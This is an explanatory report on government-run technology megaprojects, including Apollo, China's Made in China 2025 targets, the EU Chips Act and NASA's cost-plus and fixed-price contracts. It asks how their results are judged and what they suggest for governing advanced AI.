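# State megaprojects in aerospace, biotechnology and semiconductors, and what they show about steering advanced AI

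## What a state megaproject is and how its results can be judged

A state megaproject is a large technology programme that runs for years, with a government setting its goal, funding it and making the main decisions. Two famous American examples are the Manhattan Project (1939–46), which produced the first atomic bomb, and the Apollo programme (1961–72), which landed the first people on the Moon. China's government has run sixteen at the same time, set up under its 2006 science and technology plan in fields including chip manufacturing, large passenger aircraft, new drugs, nuclear reactors and Moon exploration.

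"Megaproject" is a broader term than "state megaproject". *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (Flyvbjerg, 2014) uses "megaproject" for ventures that typically cost a billion dollars or more, take many years, involve many public and private parties and affect millions of people. Airports, the Olympic Games and the Channel Tunnel between Britain and France all qualify, but the Channel Tunnel is not a state megaproject because private investors paid for it.

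Governments also pay for technology in ways that leave the direction to someone else. American law draws this distinction fairly clearly. Under the U.S. Code's *Using Procurement Contracts and Grant and Cooperative Agreements* (2021), an agency uses a procurement contract when it mainly wants to acquire something for the government's own use. It uses a grant when it wants to support a public purpose and does not expect to be substantially involved in the work, and a cooperative agreement when it does. A university with an ordinary research grant therefore runs its own project. A megaproject may give out hundreds of grants, but an official has decided what they should achieve together. A government that regulates, by contrast, restricts what people may do or when they may do it, and need not pay for any of the work.

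Grants and megaprojects can be hard to tell apart. Foray, Mowery and Nelson (2012), in *Public R&D and social challenges*, describe a long struggle over the US National Institutes of Health, which funds most government-backed medical research at American universities. Members of Congress and disease lobbies want the money spent on finding particular cures, while many biomedical scientists, including those who have traditionally run the institutes, want it spent on understanding how the body works. The approach these members of Congress favor would make the institutes much more like a megaproject.

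### What a government can steer

Steering a technology means changing how fast it develops, which form it takes, or how dangerous it is.

Speed is the easiest result to see. *Wins and Losses*, a review of research on Chinese industrial policy by the Washington think tank CSIS, includes an estimate that central and local subsidies accounted for over half of the electric vehicles sold in China between 2015 and 2018. Governments can also slow a technology down. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) gives an economic model in which people learn how dangerous a technology is partly by using it and partly by waiting. Because a technology can't be withdrawn once it is released, waiting keeps open the option of stopping later.

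The standard American nuclear power station is a good example of how a state project can shape a technology's form, because the navy's requirements shaped the civilian industry. The station's reactor is essentially a scaled-up submarine reactor, as Ohio University's *Book Review* of Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) explains. A power station on land doesn't need the light weight and quick response that a submarine reactor does. Perrow thought it very likely that engineers could design a slower reactor, which would give operators more time to think in an accident.

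A government can make a technology less dangerous by changing its design, or by changing which other technologies exist when it arrives. In *Differential technology development*, Hobbs, Swett and colleagues (2022) propose the second approach, which is to delay inventions that raise a risk and bring forward those that lower it. Their model is low-emission energy, which limits climate damage if it comes soon enough. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda on advanced AI, raises a serious doubt about how far this approach extends. It considers faster defensive technology worthwhile but unwise to rely on, since the defences would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction.

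### Who pays, who builds, who can say no

Three roles recur in these programmes. The sponsor is the government body that wants the programme to succeed and pays for it. The performer is the firm, laboratory or agency that does the work. The regulator is a body that can forbid or delay a step on safety grounds.

The US Atomic Energy Commission held two of these roles at once. In 1954 Congress gave it the job of both encouraging nuclear power and regulating its safety. The present regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, says in its own *History* that the Atomic Energy Commission tried to protect the public without imposing requirements so heavy that they would hold back the industry. During the 1960s a growing number of critics called its rules too weak on radiation, reactor safety, the siting of plants and the environment. By 1974 supporters and opponents of nuclear power agreed that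 the two jobs should be split. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) records that President Ford signed the law on 11 October 1974, and two new agencies opened the following January, one for safety and one for energy research and development.

A regulator's history of itself will naturally make the split look sensible, but the supporters' agreement is better evidence that it was. An agency that loses when a project stops has a reason to let it continue. Even if it judges the project fairly, nobody else can tell, so its approval carries less weight, which hurts the industry too.

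A hazard is any way in which a technology, or the work of developing it, can injure people or damage the environment. The people at risk may be workers and crews, users, or outsiders who neither work in the programme nor chose to use its product. Perrow also counted future generations among those at risk. These groups differ in how much they know about the hazards and whether they agreed to be exposed to them.

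American rules for commercial spaceflight closely follow that difference. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks a spacecraft to protect people not involved in the flight. It does not certify the craft as safe for passengers, who must be told the risks, be able to ask questions and consent in writing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety*, the agency is not allowed to propose safety rules for the people on board before 2028. By May 2025, these flights had killed no passengers, government astronauts or members of the public, but one crew member had died in a 2014 test flight of Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo. With so few flights, this record is weak evidence about the danger to any of these groups.

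### Four tests, and how they disagree

A programme can be judged by whether it met its target, kept to its budget and achieved more than would have happened without it, and by whom or what it harmed.

The target test is simple for a Moon landing, but harder when the target is vague or the sponsor judges the results. In 2016 Science and Technology Daily, in an article on the website of China's science ministry, reported that the country's major special projects had "basically met their objectives" over the previous five years. The article lists many products, such as chips in mass production and a large 4G network, but does not compare them with the original goals one by one. Nobody outside the government could make that comparison for some of the projects, because the published plan identifies only thirteen of them. The others are presumably military, as the National Research Council's *China's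 Medium- and Long-Term Plan* (2012) notes.

By Flyvbjerg's count, nine out of ten megaprojects run over budget, and overruns of up to 50 per cent are common. Flyvbjerg also reasons that if one in ten comes in on budget, one in ten on schedule and one in ten delivers its promised benefits, then about one in a thousand does all three. That calculation assumes the three outcomes are independent. In Flyvbjerg's data on construction projects, each extra year of building goes with a bigger overrun, so the real figure is probably higher. Much of the evidence comes from construction and computer systems, where engineers know more at the start than they do in a research programme.

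An overrun can come from a dishonest budget as much as from wasteful work. Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco, wrote in 2013 that in civic projects "the first budget is really just a down payment".

The counterfactual, or what would have happened without the programme, is the hardest thing to establish because nobody can observe it. Sponsors tend to assert it. For example, the 2016 Chinese article credits the infectious-disease project with the quick development of tests and vaccines for H7N9 bird flu and Ebola, and says this would have been impossible otherwise, but offers no comparison to support the claim. Researchers have to build a comparison, either from a model of the industry or from similar places that had no programme.

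Judged by scale, China's shipbuilding policy clearly succeeded. In the 2000s the government named shipbuilding a pillar industry and set national output goals of 15 million deadweight tons by 2010 and 22 million by 2015. China's share of the world's shipbuilding rose from less than a tenth at the turn of the century to more than half by 2023.

The financial results are harder to judge, because support came as cheap land, easy licences, low-interest loans, subsidised materials and credit for buyers, with no obvious budget to compare it with. The economists Panle Jia Barwick, Myrto Kalouptsidi and Nahim Bin Zahur estimated the total at 550 billion yuan between 2006 and 2013, then modelled how the industry would have developed with less support or none. CSIS summarises their results. China's market share would have grown anyway, but more slowly. Three quarters of the growth came at the expense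 of Japanese and South Korean yards, and only a quarter added to world output. Over their lifetimes, Chinese firms gained about 18 yuan in profit for every 100 yuan of subsidy. The largest share of the money went to attracting new firms, many of them unproductive, and the number of shipyards fell by more than half between 2009 and 2020.

Whether that is a success depends on whether Beijing wanted profits or shipyards. Governments often want several things at once, some of them military, and a policy can make a country less dependent on foreign suppliers without raising productivity. Verdicts on Made in China 2025, China's best-known industrial plan, vary with the measure for the same reason. A return on subsidies, however carefully calculated, also leaves out harms such as injured workers and polluted water, which need to be counted separately.

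A project can also work well and still fail economically. The Channel Tunnel works, and passengers like it, but its construction cost 80 per cent more than planned and its revenues were half the forecast. A later evaluation that Flyvbjerg cites concluded that the British economy would have been better off without it.

### Why famous successes mislead

People who want a government to take on a hard problem usually ask for a new Apollo or a new Manhattan Project. They rarely ask for a new War on Cancer, which President Nixon launched in 1971 and which has a far more mixed record. President Biden revived that effort in 2022 on the anniversary of Kennedy's Moon speech and called it a "moonshot".

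Choosing cases because they succeeded is a form of selection bias that has misled serious scholars. In 1967 the economist Albert Hirschman argued that it helps when planners underestimate the difficulty of big projects, because they also underestimate their own ingenuity and would otherwise never begin. He based this on eleven projects and privately admitted tilting the analysis towards unexpected successes. An earlier study by John Sawyer, which inspired his argument, had deliberately left out failures. In the much larger set of projects that Flyvbjerg draws on, promoters underestimate costs and overestimate benefits, so the two errors add up instead of cancelling out as Hirschman expected.

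Even when an account of a project's success is accurate, its lessons may not apply to other problems. Foray and colleagues think the Manhattan Project and Apollo are the wrong models for most present problems. Each aimed at one technical capability and ended on reaching it. The government supplied all the money and was the only customer, so the new technology did not have to win over private buyers or displace an older product with powerful backers. Public opinion also helped. Boston Review's *back down to earth* points out that the Moon landing had critics but no large group of passionate opponents, and that Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for COVID-19 vaccines, had wide support until the vaccines arrived. A mission to reduce inequality would face strong opposition from the start.

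A second bias comes from the sponsor's choice of what to support. If officials back an industry that is already growing, they will take credit for its continued growth. China's electric-car makers had large subsidies, but they also had a young technology, few entrenched foreign rivals, and batteries that get cheaper and better as factories make more of them. Fuel-cell vehicles were eligible for the same kinds of subsidy and failed. *The Challenges of Chinese Industrial Policy* ties part of China's earlier gains to economic liberalisation and a favourable population structure, and describes the evidence on industrial policy itself as mixed. Governments also prop up weak firms, and in those cases a simple before-and-after comparison makes the support look less effective than it was.

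Comparing countries solves some of these problems, because it includes failures and lets a country without a programme serve as a rough counterfactual. In semiconductors, for example, the research that CSIS reviews found that China had progressed more slowly than other countries despite heavy state support, because it had limited access to foreign technology. Someone looking only at China might have blamed the slow progress on the size or design of the subsidies.

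But most of the countries in that research also subsidised chips, so it offers few examples of what happens without support. Countries also differ in too many ways. One study in the collection that Foray and colleagues introduce compares energy research in the United States, Britain and China, which have different populations, political systems and histories of state involvement in energy. With only three cases, nobody can say which difference produced a result. Programmes also affect each other. Chinese subsidies took customers from Japanese shipyards, so those shipyards are a poor example of an industry left alone.

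### Why the question now arises for AI

Governments face these choices now with artificial intelligence, and some are already funding programmes of their own. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which several companies are trying to build, means AI that matches people across the full range of mental work. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend; without it, a very capable system might do serious damage that nobody wanted. Officials want the economic and military benefits, but they worry about losing control of such systems and about people using them to make weapons. People have looked to other technologies for precedents. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has suggested an international body like the one that oversees nuclear energy, and others have called for a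 pause like those once proposed for genetic engineering. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) examines both of those technologies along with the internet and encryption, and finds no perfect match for AI. Vermeer chose the four mainly because influential people were already citing them, and partly because they differ from one another, so the set includes more than successes but is still limited to famous cases. None of them is a state megaproject in chips, aircraft or medicine, where governments have spent decades trying to speed up a technology while keeping it safe. AI is mostly developed by private companies, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each write their own rules for when a model is too dangerous to release, which would ordinarily be a regulator's job.

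## Setting targets, and which ones were met

Officials usually start a state megaproject by setting goals and deadlines. The best-documented recent case is Made in China 2025, a ten-year plan that China's cabinet, the State Council, published in 2015 to move Chinese factories from cheap goods to advanced ones. It covered ten sectors, including chips, aircraft and spacecraft, ships, electric cars and medicines. The government set so many numerical targets with deadlines that outsiders can check the results, which was much harder with the megaprojects of 2006.

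### Where the numbers came from

Most of the numbers are in a technology roadmap of October 2015, usually called the Green Book, which lists over 250 targets. Blaugher, Gordon and Dagher-Margosian (2025), in *Made in China 2025*, a staff paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describe how it came about. A government advisory body consulted 48 academics and more than 400 industry experts and senior representatives, who generally started from forecasts of markets and technology. Where China was already strong, as in shipbuilding and high-speed rail, the targets largely continued the existing trend. Elsewhere the drafters probably raised some of them to fit goals that the leadership had already announced. The main one was a self-sufficiency rate of 70 per cent by 2025 in "core basic components and key basic materials". (A self-sufficiency rate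 is the share of a country's demand for a product that domestic producers meet.)

The government calls the Green Book non-binding and its industry ministry has described it as purely scientific, but most observers treat it as political. Rhodium Group's *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?*, a study commissioned by the US Chamber of Commerce, reports that a vice-premier endorsed it and that major Chinese banks cite it in their reports as guidance for lending. Its targets can evidently influence lending even though they have no legal force. They seem to have had less effect on direct grants, which grew at least as fast for listed companies outside the ten sectors as for those inside.

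Kim and VerWey (2019), in *The Potential Impacts of the Made in China 2025 Roadmap*, analysed a revised 2017 edition of the Green Book for the US International Trade Commission. In that edition, the drafters forecast that China would buy about $241 billion of chips in 2020 and make $140 billion worth. Dividing production by purchases gives the 2020 target of 58 per cent, up from 49 per cent in the 2015 edition. To reach the new target, production had to more than double in four years while the market grew by a third.

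Kim and VerWey doubted nearly every figure the drafters used. The drafters expected China to buy 70 per cent of the world's chips by 2030, which must include chips that go into phones and computers for export. Kim and VerWey thought rising wages would push some of that assembly work to Southeast Asia. The drafters' starting figure of 33 per cent self-sufficiency in 2016 was also generous. It counted every chip made in China, although foreign companies such as Samsung and Intel made most of them. It also assumed that China exported no chips, yet in 2018 China exported $43 billion worth of memory chips alone. IC Insights, a market research firm, put self-sufficiency in 2018 at 15.3 per cent.

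Rhodium Group found three meanings of "self-sufficiency" in the Green Book: goods made in China by anyone, goods that Chinese firms design and make, and goods whose parts are also local and under Chinese control. A CT scanner that the Dutch company Philips builds in China counts only under the first. One executive told Rhodium that companies had been "quietly told" that production inside China could count. The vagueness may be deliberate, since it lets officials tighten or relax a target without changing the number.

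Sources disagree on what the chip target was. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents American chipmakers, gives it as 70 per cent by 2025, the same as the general goal for components and materials. Blaugher and colleagues use 50 per cent by 2020, but concede in a footnote that the Green Book gave a projection, not an explicit goal. Rhodium Group sees no explicit target.

### The results in space, aviation, chips and medicine

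Blaugher and colleagues picked forty targets and graded each one. China did best in space, where it met four of five. By 2020 it had worldwide satellite coverage, had brought back samples from the Moon and had built new launch rockets, including the heavy-lift Long March 5. In 2021 it landed a rover on Mars. It missed only the 2020 date for its space station, which it finished in 2022. The government had funded this work for a long time, and Moon exploration was already one of the 2006 megaprojects, so the drafters were partly putting dates on projects that engineers had under way. China's space record looks slightly worse on a longer list of targets. The South China Morning Post compiled more than 260 goals for its 2024 investigation, *Made in China 2025*, and found that an asteroid mission had slipped from 2023 to 2025 and that a satellite-internet network was behind schedule.

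In aviation China missed all seven targets. Its state-owned planemaker delivered a 150-seat airliner in 2023, against a target of 2020. A 280-seat jet due by 2025 was still in detailed design, and a home-built jet engine due the same year was still in trials. Chinese planes were meant to take 10 per cent of the domestic market for large airliners and got about 7 per cent. The other three targets were shares of world markets: 15 per cent for helicopters, 10 to 20 per cent for turboprops and 40 per cent for general aviation, which mostly means small private and business aircraft. China sold almost no turboprops abroad, and American and European companies held at least 90 per cent of the helicopter market. The evidence on general aviation is weaker, because it consists of two Chinese companies' 2 per cent share of the revenue of the hundred largest aerospace firms, which make far more than small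 planes.

The chip results were also poor. China's self-sufficiency in chips was 16.6 per cent in 2020, against the projected 50 per cent. Chinese suppliers were supposed to provide half of the country's chipmaking equipment by 2020, but in late 2024 they provided 16 per cent. China was supposed to have more than 14 per cent of the world market by 2020, but in 2022 it accounted for 11 per cent of the global industry's value added.

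The gap between 16.6 and 50 is probably misleading, though, because the target and the result seem to use different measures. The 16.6 per cent is close to IC Insights' figure for 2018 but only half of what the drafters claimed for 2016, and self-sufficiency is unlikely to have halved in four years. China would almost certainly have missed on a consistent measure too, because the 2018 figure and the 16.6 per cent suggest a gain of about one percentage point in two years. It did much better in the older types of chip that go into cars and most other electronics, where its share of world production capacity rose from 19 per cent in 2015 to 33 per cent in 2023.

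China's results in medicine were mixed. It wanted foreign regulators to approve five to ten of its new drugs by 2025, and the US Food and Drug Administration has approved seven since 2019. China also wanted 20 to 30 innovative drugs in commercial production at home, and its regulators approved 26 in 2022 alone. The American approvals are better evidence of progress because the Chinese government had no say in them. From 2015 it sped up approvals at home, which encouraged companies to develop more drugs but also made the domestic target easier to hit. Rhodium Group reports that China missed its 2020 goals for foreign approval, which included registering 10 to 20 chemical drugs in developed countries.

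China did less well in medical equipment. Hospitals were supposed to buy 70 per cent of their high-value devices from domestic suppliers. In 2024 the domestic share was 52 per cent for life-support equipment, 46 per cent for diagnostic laboratory equipment and 26 per cent for imaging machines. China did meet a target of five to ten "internationally recognised" brands, but it is much easier to claim success on that target than on market share.

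### Why graders disagree

Blaugher and colleagues conclude that China broadly met its goals in five of the ten sectors. They report that the South China Morning Post found China had achieved 86 per cent of all its targets, while the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China judged that it led the world in three sectors and still depended heavily on foreign suppliers in seven. An academic quoted in *Made in China 2025*, from the Chinese business school CKGSB, puts the share of targets met at 60 to 70 per cent. Mischer (2025), in a comment for the Berlin think tank MERICS also titled *Made in China 2025*, rates three sectors as strong, five as moderate and two as weak.

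Much of the disagreement comes from people judging different things. The South China Morning Post discusses aerospace mainly through satellites and spacecraft, and reports that China achieved almost all the goals. Mischer judges the same sector by its airliner and ranks it among the two weakest sectors. Blaugher and colleagues avoid the problem by rating space and aviation separately.

Graders also use different criteria. In the Rhodium study, Boullenois, Black and Rosen (2025) rate each sector on how far it depends on imports and on foreign firms, whether it leads technologically and whether it competes globally. They rate medicine poorly on both kinds of dependence, because foreign products still dominate much of the Chinese market, including about 80 per cent of the market for monoclonal antibodies, a major class of modern drugs. Blaugher and colleagues count medicine among the successes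 because China won the approvals it wanted. The assessments are reversed for tractors and harvesters. Boullenois and colleagues rate China well on both kinds of dependence there, while Blaugher and colleagues point out that foreign brands have about 80 per cent of high-end sales.

Some targets were poor measures of an industry's strength. The Green Book called for Chinese train makers to earn 40 per cent of their sales abroad by 2025, and they reached about 16 per cent. During those years China more than doubled its own high-speed network, which kept the industry busy at home. Boullenois and colleagues still rate rail strong on all four of their measures. China met its goal of having one or two of the world's top five robotics companies, but only because a Chinese firm bought the German robot maker Kuka in 2016.

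The government's aims changed too. In 2018 the United States put tariffs on $50 billion of Chinese goods, explicitly naming industries in Made in China 2025, and China soon stopped mentioning the plan in public. Mischer argues that the plan's original purpose was to keep the economy growing past middle income, and that self-reliance became the overriding goal only after the trade war began. Judging the plan by its 2015 targets therefore partly measures progress toward goals that were no longer Beijing's top priority.

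The organisations that judged whether China met its targets have interests in the answer. The South China Morning Post belongs to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, and its headline presented the results as proof that American sanctions had failed. It quotes a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Engineering who says China has "basically achieved the vision", but the academy's consulting centre helped write the 2017 roadmap. The academy also publishes an index of manufacturing strength, in which China came fourth in 2012 and was still fourth in 2022, though much closer to Germany and Japan. Members of the American Chamber of Commerce compete with Chinese firms, and a commission that Congress set up to monitor China has reason to emphasise Chinese strength.

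None of these marks shows what the plan caused. The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Made in China 2025* (2026) dates the transformation of Chinese industry to before 2015 and says only that the plan "coincided with" faster growth. China's success in drones is hard to credit to the targets, because the Green Book set only vague goals for them. The Chinese company DJI has almost 70 per cent of the world market, and it already had half of the North American market in 2015. The government did help DJI, through subsidies and state investment, but without setting it a numerical target.

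### Europe's 20 per cent

The European Union also set a single numerical target, to make 20 per cent of the world's chips by 2030. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Chips Act 2.0 Finally Match Resources to Rhetoric?*, the target first appeared in a 2021 plan called the Digital Compass. It became the main objective of the European Chips Act, which took effect in 2023 with an expected €86 billion of public and private money behind it.

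In *The EU's strategy for microchips* (2025), the European Court of Auditors, the EU's own auditor, found that the target and its baseline measured different things. The target covered "cutting-edge and sustainable" chips, and officials defined cutting-edge as smaller than 5 nanometres (smaller numbers mean more advanced chips). The European Commission, the EU's executive, described the target as a doubling from 10 per cent in 2020, but that 10 per cent was European-based companies' share of revenue across the whole industry. In 2020 only two companies in the world made 5-nanometre chips, in Taiwan and South Korea. Europe made nothing below 22 nanometres, so its share of cutting-edge chips was zero under the Commission's definition.

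The target did not fit the problem either. The Commission acted because of the chip shortage after the pandemic, which cut German car production to its 1975 level. But the shortage was mostly of ordinary chips, and European companies expected most of their demand to be for chips of 65 to 90 nanometres. The Commission skipped a full impact assessment, citing urgency. It also never properly evaluated an earlier strategy from 2013, which had aimed to double the value of European production. European capacity grew by 63 per cent between 2012 and 2022, but Europe's share fell because the rest of the world grew faster.

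The Commission had little control over the outcome. It was responsible for about €4.5 billion of the €86 billion and had no mandate to coordinate national governments' spending. The countries the auditors visited had not worked out what they would contribute to the 20 per cent target. Officials and chipmakers there told the auditors they saw the target as an aspiration. To reach it, Europe would have had to roughly quadruple its capacity by 2030. Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission itself forecast a rise in Europe's share from 9.8 per cent in 2022 to 11.7 per cent in 2030.

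By June 2026 the share was about 10.5 per cent, according to Agence Europe's *Semiconductors*, and the law had brought in €52 billion of investment. A €30 billion factory that the American company Intel had planned in Magdeburg had fallen through. In Science|Business' *Chips Act 2.0 hits right notes*, an official named Chastanet defends the record, arguing that the world market doubled and Europe kept its share. That is a fair point, because Europe had been losing share for two decades and might have kept losing it without the law. But it is hard to be sure, because the published percentages do not all measure the same thing.

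On 3 June 2026 the European Commission put forward a replacement, the *Proposal for the Chips Act 2.0* (2026). Van Gerven (2026), in *EU Chips Act 2.0 draft drops front-end manufacturing priority*, calls the old goal "far too ambitious" and reports that the Commission now wants to stimulate demand for European chips, partly through public procurement, as well as pay for factories. National governments and the European Parliament must still agree to the proposal.

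### Technical milestones and market shares

These results suggest that states tend to reach technical milestones when they are the customer, and to miss market-share targets when strong companies already hold the market. The table below counts the verdicts of Blaugher and colleagues. It treats "mixed" and "unclear" as not met, and leaves out one target, for equipment that generates power from new energy sources, because that target carries both labels.

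| Sector | Technical milestones met | Market-share and local-production targets met |
|---|---|---|
| Space | 4 of 5 | none marked |
| Aviation | 0 of 3 | 0 of 4 |
| Chips | none marked | 0 of 3 |
| Drugs and medical devices | 2 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
| Other sectors | 1 of 2 | 5 of 17 |
| All | 7 of 12 | 6 of 27 |

The difference is large, but more than half of the milestones China met were in space, and the forty targets were chosen from over 250. Space milestones may also have been easier to meet because engineers had already begun the work.

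Apollo is the best-known technical milestone. In May 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and bringing him back safely before the end of the decade. The crew of Apollo 11 did it in July 1969, five months before the deadline. The government was the only customer. Kennedy's advisers had carefully chosen a goal for which the Soviet Union's lead in rockets would matter little. The engineer Wernher von Braun told Vice-President Johnson that a Moon landing would need a rocket about ten times as powerful as any the Soviets had. Kennedy also promised a landing by a certain date, not the first landing, so the United States could have met the target even if the Soviets had landed first.

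Market share depends on what competitors do, which is why Europe's share fell even as its capacity grew. Competitors can also react to the targets themselves. The United States responded to China's targets with tariffs and, from 2022, with controls on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, which probably delayed China's advanced chip industry further.

Aviation does not fit this explanation well. Three of its seven targets were technical, and state-owned companies dominate China's airline industry, so the government was close to being the customer. China still missed all three. A few foreign companies control the know-how for engines and other key systems, and joint ventures with them did not give China enough of it. Many countries, including China, have built good military jet engines, but only three companies make commercial ones. Airlines have to keep their costs down and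 their planes flying, so they cannot accept the fuel use and maintenance that an air force can.

State purchasing can help build a domestic industry when foreign companies are willing to share technology, as it did with high-speed rail in China. In 2004 China began inviting foreign train makers, including Siemens and Kawasaki, to bid for work on its new network, on condition that they worked with Chinese manufacturers and transferred technology. By 2009 domestic manufacturers had about 85 per cent of the Chinese market, according to Rhodium Group. China could not set the same terms for chips. Its export factories needed foreign chips, so policymakers were unwilling to shut out foreign suppliers to force them to share their best technology.

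Electric cars show that states can hit market-share targets too. China wanted its own brands to have 80 per cent of the domestic market, and they had about 91 per cent in 2024. Chinese carmakers had few entrenched foreign rivals, and they were helped by subsidy rules that from 2015 to 2019 covered only cars with Chinese-made batteries. The Congressional Research Service's *Made in China 2025 and China’s Industrial Policies* describes "leapfrogging" into technologies without an established world leader as a central aim of the plan. The government also subsidised farmers who bought Chinese tractors, but the strongest foreign brands kept the top of the market because they were more reliable and had better networks for parts and repairs.

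So the strength of the existing companies matters more than the kind of target. It is less clear why they are so hard to displace. Blaugher and colleagues point to the huge investment newcomers need and to closely held know-how. Rhodium Group, however, lists high capital intensity among the conditions in which Chinese firms did best. Making ships and solar panels also takes a great deal of capital, and China now dominates both, so know-how is probably the bigger obstacle.

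Meeting a technical milestone does not guarantee a large economic return. China's launches rose from an average of 16 a year before 2015 to 68 in 2024, but its rockets still cost more to launch than SpaceX's, and its commercial launch companies had no reusable rockets. The economists Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley studied Apollo's effect on American manufacturing. They used the race with the Soviet Union to isolate the extra space spending that some places received because they already specialised in the right technologies. Output, jobs and investment in space-related manufacturing grew in those places, but the gain was about the same as other kinds of government spending produce.

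## Paying for development: cost-plus contracts, fixed prices and advance purchases

Once officials have chosen a target, they must decide how to pay the firms that will try to reach it. Nobody knows at the start what a new rocket or vaccine will cost, or whether it will work. The payment method determines who loses money if the first estimate is wrong, and affects how quickly firms work and how much they spend on safety.

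### Who pays for an overrun

A cost-plus contract repays the contractor's costs and adds a fee. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Interim Memorandum, NASA's Management of Programs and Projects after Mission Termination* (2026) describes the two main ways NASA sets that fee. In an award-fee contract, officials judge the contractor's performance and pay part of the fee based on that judgment. In an incentive-fee contract, a formula adjusts the fee by comparing the final cost with an agreed target. Under both, the government pays for overruns, and the contractor mostly risks only its fee.

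In a fixed-price milestone contract, the government and the contractor agree on a price and a list of steps before the work starts. The government pays an agreed sum each time the contractor shows that it has completed a step. The contractor covers any costs above the price and keeps the difference if the work costs less.

An advance purchase is a promise to buy a product, made before anyone knows whether it works. In the strictest version, the government pays nothing until the product has passed its test and been delivered, so the developer has to fund the development and loses all of that money if the product fails.

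Suppose a firm expects a new product to cost $1,000 million, and it ends up costing $1,500 million. On a cost-plus contract, the firm gets its costs and a fee of $80 million. On a fixed-price contract, it gets $1,100 million in five equal payments, the last for passing the final test. With an advance purchase, it gets $1,500 million on delivery. That price is higher than the fixed price because the firm gets nothing if it fails. If it expects a one-in-three chance of failure and a cost of $1,000 million, it needs a price of $1,500 million to break even on average.

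| Payment method | If the product works, the government pays | Firm's result | If it fails the final test, the government pays | Firm's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-plus | $1,580m | gains $80m | $1,580m | gains $80m |
| Fixed-price milestones | $1,100m | loses $400m | $880m | loses $620m |
| Advance purchase | $1,500m | breaks even | nothing | loses $1,500m |

The government pays the whole $500 million overrun on the cost-plus contract and none of it on the others. An incentive fee changes this little. If the fee fell by ten cents for every dollar of overrun, the firm would still make $30 million and the government would pay $1,530 million.

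A firm on a fixed price can also abandon the project. Suppose it has completed three of the five steps and spent $900 million. Finishing would cost another $600 million and bring in only $440 million, so the firm would lose less by stopping. The government would then have paid $660 million for an unfinished product.

A firm on a cost-plus contract has no financial reason to skip a safety test, because the government pays for it. It also has little reason to hurry, because the government keeps covering its costs during a delay. On a fixed price, every month of wages and every extra test comes out of the firm's profit. That encourages it to finish quickly, but also to do less about any hazard that the milestones don't cover. Having to fix its failures at its own expense limits how far it can cut corners. An advance purchase creates the same pressures more strongly, and the wait for payment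 is so long that only a firm with plenty of money can manage it.

### NASA's Moon rocket

NASA has used both kinds of contract for human spaceflight in the same years. It used mainly cost-plus contracts to buy the Space Launch System (SLS) rocket and the Orion crew capsule that rides on it for Artemis, its programme to return astronauts to the Moon. Congress originally told NASA to launch SLS by 2016, according to SpaceRef. The rocket first flew, without a crew, in November 2022, and took astronauts around the Moon in April 2026.

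Orion has the largest cost overrun among NASA's current major projects. *NASA* (2026), a yearly review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, puts Orion's development about $3.5 billion over a baseline of $6.8 billion and three years late. The final seven months of delay cost $261 million, or about $37 million a month.

NASA's inspector general once estimated that each of the first four Artemis launches would cost $4.1 billion and that the program would cost about $93 billion through 2025, as CBS News reported. Columbia Gorge News gives a later estimate of at least $4.2 billion a launch, excluding development costs. Much of the SLS is old, which weakens the usual reason for choosing cost-plus, that nobody can price something so new. Its main engines come from the Space Shuttle, yet the inspector general found $6 billion of overruns on the engine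 and booster contracts alone, according to Payload's *NASA Inspector General Highly Critical of SLS Spending*.

Early in 2026 NASA stopped work on four other parts of Artemis: a more powerful upper stage for the rocket, an adapter to go with it, a second launch tower and a living module for a planned space station near the Moon. The NASA Office of Inspector General found that their combined contract value had grown from nearly $2.8 billion to $5.9 billion. The engineering company Bechtel agreed in 2019 to build the launch tower for $383 million, but by 2026 the contract was worth almost $1.6 billion (GAO, using a figure from NASA, reports over $1.1 billion). Bechtel had underestimated the job, and under this type of contract NASA had to cover the extra cost. NASA's main way to put pressure on Bechtel was the award fee. The auditors questioned nearly $6 million in fees that NASA paid despite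 poor performance, a small amount compared with the growth in cost.

But the contract type doesn't explain all of this. NASA ordered the tower before engineers had settled the design of the upper stage it would serve. On the adapter, NASA's own changes added $203 million to the contract, while the contractor's overruns added $62 million. Under a fixed-price contract, NASA would still have paid for its own changes.

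Official baselines can also hide cost growth. NASA did not set an official cost baseline for the tower until June 2024, five years into the contract, and then set it at about $1.8 billion. As a result, NASA had reported no overrun when GAO reviewed the project in 2026, even though the tower had already cost several times its original price.

### Fixed prices for capsules

NASA turned to fixed prices to replace the Space Shuttle, which it retired in 2011. Its Commercial Cargo programme paid companies to develop spacecraft to carry supplies to the International Space Station. In 2014 the Commercial Crew programme extended fixed prices to spacecraft for astronauts, with contracts for SpaceX and Boeing. Until one of their spacecraft was ready, NASA had to buy seats on Russian Soyuz capsules for as much as $90 million each. The NASA Office of Inspector General now puts the two contracts at more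 than $8 billion, and NASA and the companies have invested several billion dollars more.

NASA hoped to have American capsules flying by 2017. It certified SpaceX's in November 2020, and by March 2026 SpaceX had flown 12 crews for NASA. Boeing's capsule, Starliner, has done much worse. Universe Magazine's *$1.6 billion loss* reports that Boeing won a $4.2 billion contract in 2014 and first flew astronauts in June 2024. Thrusters failed and helium leaked on that flight, and NASA brought the capsule home without its crew. NASA has since turned one of Boeing's six planned crew missions into a cargo flight and cancelled two others.

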